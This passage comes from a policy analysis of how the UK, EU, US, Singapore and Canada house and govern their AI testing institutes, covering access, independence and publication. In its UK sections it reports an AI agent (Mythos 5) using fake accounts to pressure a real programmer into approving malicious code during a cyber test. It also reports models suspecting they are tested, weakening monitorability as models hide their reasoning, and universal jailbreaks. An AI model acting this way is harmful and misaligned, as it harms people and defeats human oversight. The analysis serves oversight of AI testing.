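The shorter list may have helped the testers focus, and elected ministers have a fair claim to set priorities. But Parliament did not vote on the change, and a later minister could remove loss of control from the list in the same way.

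Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the institute's parent department the same month. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI use, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake and warned that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The institute kept publishing important results through the summer and autumn, so the move has probably done little damage to its testing so far. In early December its website still listed it as part of the old department.

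### Access by permission

In May 2024 the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and asked the government to name any that had refused. Ministers have mostly not disclosed this information. After Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested".

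Ministers have been more open about access when the answer reflected well on the government. In June 2026, one told the House of Lords that the institute was among only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the government confirms access only when doing so makes it look good, outsiders cannot tell how often companies refuse.

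When companies cooperate, the access can be deep. Ticong reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers versions of its systems from several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees, and internal security information. The testers also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan told MPs that the institute had found many vulnerabilities that companies then fixed before release. The answer did not include a count or a list, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the vulnerabilities were.

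Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first major model a company had withheld from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the committee's concerns in 2024. The institute did get pre-release access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out at about the same time.

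The most likely reason for Anthropic's decision emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed Politico's report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request. An American official said that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the companies were American. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. These accounts make it less likely that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its critical report in August, though they do not rule that out.

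In economic models of capture, a company decides whether to cooperate with its tester, but in this case a foreign government seems to have made much of the decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models. A British statute of the kind some reformers propose could penalise a company for refusing access, but an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might well obey its own.

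On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that early access would continue. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to a Telegraph report cited in Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Such lobbying is an advantage of being inside government, because an independent agency might not have had a cabinet-level minister to argue its case in Washington. But access secured this way is fragile. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

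The institute probably lost some of its most useful testing time because of the dispute. According to Kelly, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By the time Narayan spoke, customers had been using all three for almost three weeks.

### The test record

The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. It found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent. In every system they examined, the testers also found universal jailbreaks, which defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Safeguards were improving, though. Experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but over seven hours for a model released six months later.

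These results suggest strong elicitation, since a tester that gave up after an hour would have reported that the second model's safeguards held. But the evidence of the institute's effort comes from the institute itself.

Comparing one generation of models with the next shows the value of regular access most clearly. A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have a second model read its actions and written reasoning, and stop it before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-release tests to track whether this still works, and found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) sets out the findings for a wider audience. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing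 down their reasoning, and they are better able to control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. A single developer could run such tests on its own models, but it could not easily see whether its competitors' models were changing in the same way.

Models may also behave differently because they realise they are being tested. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85 per cent of the institute's runs. When the institute had it review transcripts, the model missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the other model's reasoning. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic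 both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of the test. The disagreement is a good sign for the institute's independence, because a captured tester would have been more likely to accept the developer's explanation.

Other teams can repeat only part of this work. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the US centre and published the results. But it keeps its most sensitive tests private. Partner institutes with security clearance could repeat those tests, and the institute could publish whether the results matched.

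The institute has become much more willing to name the models it tests. Its first public results, in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). About a week after Anthropic announced the model, ministers cited the test in a letter telling businesses that AI could now do hacking work that used to need rare expertise (Jarvis, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026). If Gailmard and Patty are right that experts stay where their knowledge has influence, this kind of attention should help the institute keep its staff.

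### When the institute caused the incident

In August 2026 the institute published a report on an incident in one of its own cyber tests. It had given AI agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code. The government informed Parliament of the incident in written statement HCWS314 on 7 September.

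The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how staff design tests and test environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber authority, helped with the work. By 1 October the institute was able to resume most of its testing.

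The institute behaved much better than Japan's nuclear agency did before the Fukushima accident. It disclosed its mistake while it was asking companies to trust it with unreleased models. But it also investigated its own failure, and the other main source of information was Anthropic, which had developed the model that took most of the unauthorised actions. An outside investigator with access to the logs would have given the public a more credible account.

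### How close is it to ministers?

The government buys from, courts and tests the same companies. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. Its new Sovereign AI unit negotiated the deal, and the government said it wanted more such agreements to raise productivity. The partnership did not stop the institute from naming Anthropic's model in a very unflattering report eighteen months later.

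Some of the politicians and advisers who shaped Britain's AI policy have since gone to work for Anthropic. Sunak became a senior adviser, and the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, took a job there while chairing ARIA, a government research funder. The government reportedly let Clifford hold both positions at first. After Clifford resigned from ARIA, the Business and Trade Committee sought an explanation in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked what assessment of the conflict of interest had been made beforehand. Although these cases do not involve the people who run the tests, it matters who talks to the ministers above them.

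The institute's leaders are close to government. Its director, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's adviser on AI. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Narayan credited Leung with helping to establish AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Leung then became vice-chair and also security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, whose job includes using AI to increase growth, according to the Cabinet Office. The new arrangement is probably less troubling, because Leung no longer runs the technical work and advises the taskforce only on security. But the institute still shares a senior figure with a body that wants AI to spread quickly.

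In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The government was moving the institute to a new department that summer, and staff were dealing with the agent incident, so the delay may have been simple disorganisation. A more lasting obstacle to parliamentary scrutiny is that civil servants who appear before committees speak on behalf of their ministers, so even a prompt meeting would not have given MPs a fully independent witness.

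The best evidence of candour is a letter that de Zoete and the research director, Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November. They wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The prime minister's office published the letter the next day.

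An institute captured by the industry would be unlikely to write this letter, but the letter is weaker evidence of independence from ministers. Prime Minister Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee on the day it was published while calling for an international agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), so it supported an argument he wanted to make. A letter warning that the government's own use of AI was unsafe would be a harder test of independence, especially now that the Cabinet Office is responsible for spreading AI through the civil service.

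The institute's success has brought it more work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it is helping to plan the response to incidents involving AI agents. Faisal reports that it will also publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in mid-December, and that Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Unlike the earlier pilot study of workers' productivity, these tasks use the testers' expertise, but they need the same few senior people as testing does. There is no public sign yet that they have delayed a test.

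### The EU AI Office and its legal powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024 inside the department responsible for digital policy. The AI Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and it is not a separate legal body. The Commission planned for 140 staff and had more than 125 by 2025. That total is a poor guide to how many people can test a model, because the staff also work on regulation, research funding and helping European firms adopt AI. Only one of the Office's original five units specialised in AI safety.

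The Office has the powers that the UK institute lacks. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. The evaluators can get access through the developer's interface or by other means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

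Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer for refusing, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. How much this deters the company depends on how likely it thinks a fine is. If it sees only a 10 per cent chance of the full fine, refusing would cost it an expected €60 million, and a developer that stood to gain more than that from an undisturbed launch might refuse.

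These powers do not amount to pre-deployment access, because the Act lets developers release a model without waiting for an official test. The Commission can order an evaluation when the information it has received is not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Both situations are more likely to arise after release. The Act applies to models on the European market, so it may also not cover a model that a company offers only to American organisations. The AI Office can therefore expect less early access under the Act than the UK institute has often obtained through developers' goodwill.

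The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay, and both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access to Mythos before then, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*. This suggests that the AI Office could face the same resistance from the US government. But ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers under the Act, so the delay does not show that those powers failed.

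The Office also needs people who can use its access well. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological and cyber risks. Contractors can supply scarce skills quickly, but many specialist evaluators also work for developers, much as Britain's fire-testing laboratory worked for manufacturers. Because the Commission would choose and pay the contractors, it could bar any that had recently worked for the company being evaluated.

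A harder problem to fix is that the Commission both promotes and polices AI, as Japan's economy ministry did with nuclear power. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The comparison with Japan is imperfect, because the Commission wants European companies to grow, but the most advanced models the AI Office oversees are mainly American. Promotion might make the Commission lenient towards European developers and strict towards foreign ones. Trade pressure pushes it to be lenient towards American developers, because President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The commissioners who decide whether to fine an American developer also have to consider the risk of a trade dispute.

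The Act provides one partial safeguard, a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so experts outside the Commission can raise a problem that officials would rather avoid. But the Act does not require the Commission to act on an alert, or to publish the alert or the results of any evaluation that follows.

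## An AI institute inside a standards agency: the United States

The US centre is housed in NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's director stands between the centre's testers and the commerce secretary, but this gave the centre very little protection in 2026.

### The case for NIST

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It maintains the country's reference measures, calibrates instruments and writes voluntary technical guidance for companies. It cannot fine companies, so developers have less to fear from showing it an unfinished model.

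NIST's staff also study measurement for its own sake. NIST has asked AI evaluators about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. For example, a model's score on a set of maths problems may be a poor guide to how well it reasons about mathematics in general. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre asked the public to comment on its draft advice for testers, as TRAI does with its proposals.

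The agency struggled to earn its reputation for neutrality. In 1953 the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the director of the bureau after its tests found that a popular battery additive did not work. Scientists protested, Weeks let the director stay, and a panel from the National Academy of Sciences upheld the tests. The bureau's reputation protected it in the way Carpenter describes, but the bureau was more than 50 years old by then, while the US centre was less than three when its own troubles began.

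The obvious drawback of NIST as a host is that it is supposed to help companies. It can't punish them, but its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness.

### A new name and a new mission

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Its best-known early work was two joint tests with the UK institute in late 2024, one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of o1.

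In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the institute's name. He explained that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

The new mission kept testing and added other work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and works towards American dominance of international standards. These last two jobs make its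 position in the international network awkward, because other members may want rules that it is supposed to resist.

In a March presentation to its outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, starting with the spread of AI through the American economy. None of the five was testing American models for dangerous abilities, though a later slide included cyber, chemical and biological tests. The presentation also covered the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to AI risk. The plan also told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". An elected government may choose what its testers study, but such instructions make it harder for a standards agency to rely on its reputation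 for neutrality.

### The summer of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. It dropped Burns during the hiring process and picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department gave no reason. Mitchell points out that the administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Burns would also have been in charge of testing a very recent employer's models, which was a reasonable argument against the appointment, but the department could have had someone else judge those models.

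On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second testing process. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, summarise how it should work:

- Within 60 days, agencies had to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
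- The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The model would then go first to "trusted partners" chosen with the government's help.
- Nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The NSA director must consult several officials before deciding, but none of those named in the summary comes from the Commerce Department. In March the NSA was an ordinary member of a testing taskforce that the centre chaired. Three months later the NSA director had the final say on the most sensitive models and could also decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

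A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the centre because of growing national security concerns. The centre was reportedly told to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from the president's own party, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers and companies improve their own tests. He also valued the centre's public warnings about Chinese models. His objection rested more on American competitiveness than on the public's right to know about American models.

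Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for no more than about a month, took over as acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

### Closer to the White House

The centre's latest name uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's main AI page was using the term by 30 September.

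On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would begin reporting to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said instead that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the centre. If so, the White House was already involved in managing the centre at about the time Burns lost the job.

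The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November described the new reporting line as informal. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The complaint about coordination is believable. By October the Treasury, the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency, two White House offices and the centre all had some part in AI security, and the president had just put the director of national intelligence in charge of coordinating AI policy. Two sets of testers asking a developer for the same model in the same month would waste everyone's time. But the White House could have solved that by agreeing a timetable and a single contact for each company, without supervising the people who write up the results.

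### What did the centre stop publishing?

The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too sweeping. The publications listed by NIST since the reported order in June include:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, dated 8 July (it quotes a share valuation from 17 July, so the public version must be slightly later);
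- a joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July;
- an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August;
- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without permission during training or testing, on 16 October;
- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments on draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people do things, on 24 November.

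The first three are test reports on Chinese models, and the other two give advice on method. No report on the list since June has an American model as its main subject, so the Associated Press was probably right about the results that matter most to the American public. But the last such reports before the June order were the joint tests with the UK in late 2024, eighteen months earlier, so the order alone doesn't seem to explain the gap.

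CAISI did make one change soon after the order, leaving the best American models unnamed in its report on the Chinese model Kimi K3. About two weeks earlier, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had named the American models it compared with GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 per cent. The unnamed models in the later report averaged 76.2 per cent against 32.2 for Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Readers could therefore learn that some American models had become very good at writing attacks, but not which ones. The developers or the UK institute may have asked for the names to be left out, so the change doesn't prove that the White House intervened.

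The security argument for secrecy has some merit. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a browser could help criminals, and the developer of a closed model can fix its safeguards privately. With a Chinese model that anyone can download, a public warning may be the only way to reach the people at risk. This difference would justify the centre publishing less detail about closed models, but not withholding a plain score or the fact that a test took place.

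### One evaluation in detail: DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre's reports on Chinese models are careful. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 1 May, CAISI (2026) ran nine sets of tasks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model, so the centre could run it on rented machines without asking DeepSeek for anything. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

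To combine the results, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Given a table of successes and failures, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. The centre then rescales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

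V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The centre concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of only two months.

| Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
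|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% | 63% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% | 92% |

V4 did badly on exactly the tests that DeepSeek had left out. The centre had chosen all its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them to embarrass the company. Two of the tests also use private tasks, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training.

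The evaluation also has weaknesses. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private. The hacking score for V4 is an estimate from a sample of the tasks. The statistical method assumes that each model has a single general ability. This fits V4 poorly, because it nearly matched the best models in maths but solved fewer than half as many hacking puzzles as GPT-5.5. The eight-month figure is an average over subjects with very different results.

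The UK institute, AISI, ran separate cyber tests and found V4 and GLM-5.2 about four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US centre later judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The two government testers used mostly different tasks and reached roughly the same answer, so the eight-month figure should not reassure anyone whose main worry is hacking.

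### Is writing about rivals a sign of capture?

The centre's reports include favourable findings about Chinese models, which an office looking only for bad news about China would have left out. The V4 report disclosed that the Chinese model was cheaper to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven sets of tasks. The GLM-5.2 report found that none of the publicly known attacks tested could make the model do an attacker's work. These results weigh against the obvious suspicion that the centre has become a publicity office for American AI.

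Other governments' testers also report on Chinese models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that Japan's institute published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks. Open-weight models are the easiest to report on because the tester needs no agreement with the developer. The US centre's agreements with American developers, by contrast, provide for sharing results in confidence.

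The better test is how an institute handles models made in its own country. The UK has few leading developers, but its institute has published unflattering reports about companies the government is courting. The US centre has tested American models under its agreements and kept most of the results private, while following a presidential instruction to publish on Chinese models. The government's aims have therefore shaped the centre's priorities, and probably its choice of what to publish, which is partial political capture. There is no evidence that they have shaped its findings. American developers also benefit when results stay private, as one would expect from Laffont and Tirole's model, and an outsider cannot separate their influence from the government's.

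### The centre against the five yardsticks

The centre had good access to models until the summer. By March it had agreements with three leading developers. These let it test models before and after release and waived the usual terms of service so that it could attack the models' safeguards. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. The models kept their trained-in refusals, so this access was more limited than the "helpful only" access the UK institute asks for. Since Executive Order 14409, the most valuable early access may go to the NSA's classified process instead.

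The centre tests models consistently but makes only a modest effort to draw out their full abilities. It gave every model the same simple software for using tools and capped the V4 hacking puzzles at one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The joint Kimi K3 test allowed 100 million tokens on its cyber range, a simulated company network. With that limit, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, succeeding in one of ten attempts. Equal limits make a comparison fair, but a low limit can understate what all the models can do. The centre admits that its scores on one well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for a similar reason.

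Replication is one of the centre's strengths because it publishes its settings, uses many public tests and has worked with the UK institute. But anyone trying to repeat the work will still find small discrepancies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 per cent in the centre's own earlier report, and does not explain the difference.

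The centre does worst on publishing unwelcome findings and on keeping staff. A foreign company with no voice in Washington is the easiest to criticise. At the March meeting, NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, and the centre then went through two choices of director in four months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might have good reasons to want a competent government tester, but it is a bad sign when a company the centre tests lobbies harder for the centre's budget than its parent department does.

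### The host or the missing statute?

NIST probably deserves credit for the centre's careful methods, since it kept producing drafts and inviting comments while its leaders came and went. Being housed at NIST also explains some of the centre's weaknesses. Ordinary federal hiring makes it hard to compete for researchers, and NIST's duty to help industry made it natural to turn the centre from a safety tester into the companies' point of contact. Japan's nuclear inspectors had a much worse form of this last problem.

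Most of the events of 2025 and 2026 have more to do with the lack of a statute. No act of Congress fixed the centre's name, mission or reporting line, so a commerce secretary could change them by announcement. Nor did any act give its director a term or require it to publish, and the White House could reportedly stop publication with an instruction. A House bill would now put the centre into law. A legal duty to publish would have been the most useful protection in 2026.

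The UK institute also has no statute, but it has kept its funding and continued to publish because successive British governments wanted a prominent tester. The American government wanted a quieter centre, with more of the work done in secret. A statute matters most when a government's wishes change. It would not have kept the NSA out, because a president can set up a classified process alongside any civilian one, and some cyber tests need secret information. But with a statute, the centre could have kept publishing its unclassified results alongside that process.

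## AI institutes housed in universities or spread across a network: Singapore, Canada and India

Singapore, Canada and India have placed much of their AI safety work in universities and research institutes, where it is less closely tied to government than the testing bodies in London and Washington are. There is no public record of any of the three national institutes testing a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) before its release.

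### What a university can and cannot offer

Academic freedom lets professors choose their own research questions and publish findings that their employer or the government dislikes. Peer review can expose badly designed tests. Universities can also take on foreign specialists, students and visiting engineers without following civil service rules.

However, professors who choose their own subjects may drop dull ones. Universities reward new ideas, but much of testing is repetitive. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, publishing papers is the easily measured task, so professors are likely to neglect rerunning old tests on new models. Peer review is also slow. At the pace the UK institute estimated in February 2026, leading models' cyber abilities would more than double during a six-month review. Researchers can post their results earlier, but without peer review.

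Some tests of weapons risks require rooms and networks approved for classified material, which few university departments have. A developer may hesitate to send an unreleased model to a campus open to students and visitors. Research grants also end, sometimes just as a team has become good at its work.

### Singapore: a university centre with a government agency in charge

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The institute has no statute of its own. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the lead agency. IMDA sets baseline policy, represents the institute abroad and shares the technical work with the university. It is also responsible for helping the technology and media industries grow. The institute has not made clear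 who would decide whether to publish a report that IMDA disliked.

The university's Digital Trust Centre opened in 2022, before it had any role as a safety institute, and its *About Us* page still lists helping companies develop products among its aims. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave it S$50 million for five years from October 2022, or about US$7.8 million a year, which is less than the US centre's budget. The grant has to cover all the Singapore centre's research on digital trust and is due to end in autumn 2027. The centre also aims to train 100 researchers and engineers, but that target is for the whole field, so it doesn't show how many AI testers the centre has.

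Singapore has concentrated on risks that larger institutes may neglect, especially how AI behaves in languages other than English. It worked with Japan's institute on translating safety tests, and with Canada's on studying whether AI graders judge consistently across languages. Inconsistent graders could make a model look safer in one language than another even if it behaved the same in both.

Singapore and South Korea also tested whether AI agents leak private data during ordinary office and customer service work. In 12 realistic tasks, agents sometimes did the job correctly but mishandled the data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* page. A tester who counted only completed tasks would have missed those failures.

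In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to explore ways for Singapore to get access to frontier models for testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but it cannot by itself promise access to their unreleased models. Anthropic signed its own agreement with Singapore's government on 14 October. That day its regional head of policy said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

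Koh also notes that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. More than 1,500 government technology officers use Anthropic's coding tool. The state therefore invests in Anthropic, buys from it and may test its models. There is no evidence that GIC has tried to influence the institute, but a bad test result could reduce the value of the state's shares. Singapore could reduce this worry by disclosing the shareholding in every report on an Anthropic model and letting the university publish without IMDA's consent.

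AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA has also announced a scheme to accredit private AI testing firms. This could add skilled people quickly, but Britain's fire-testing laboratory was accredited and still helped its clients pass tests.

### Canada: independent research, government testing

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 inside the federal innovation department, with C$50 million from that year's budget, The Logic reported. The institute has no basis in statute. The department gave C$27 million of the money to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds scientists at universities and other institutes. Two professors direct CIFAR's programme, which *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) describes as independent. CIFAR is protected from ministers mainly by being a separate organisation, though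 its funders include the federal and provincial governments and some corporations.

In *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada separates research that academics propose from projects that the government directs, which include joint testing with other countries. This arrangement lets a professor studying disinformation publish freely but gives less protection to the officials who test models, who need it more because they work for a minister and follow the government's priorities.

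In 2025 CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 each. One team is building safeguards for companion chatbots, and another is developing a system to detect disinformation campaigns. A study by the Vector Institute in Toronto came closest to model testing, comparing the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models that were already available. The projects are worthwhile, but C$200,000 would not fund a specialist team to test every important release for long.

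In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034 and to support Canadian AI companies, and it treats public trust as a way to get people to use AI. The institute's parent department therefore has a reason to prefer reassuring results, although Canada also pays for research that could embarrass the industry.

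The Canadian government is spending much more on another approach to safety. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is trying to build a safer kind of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). If LawZero succeeds, Canada's institute may have to test a system that its own government helped fund.

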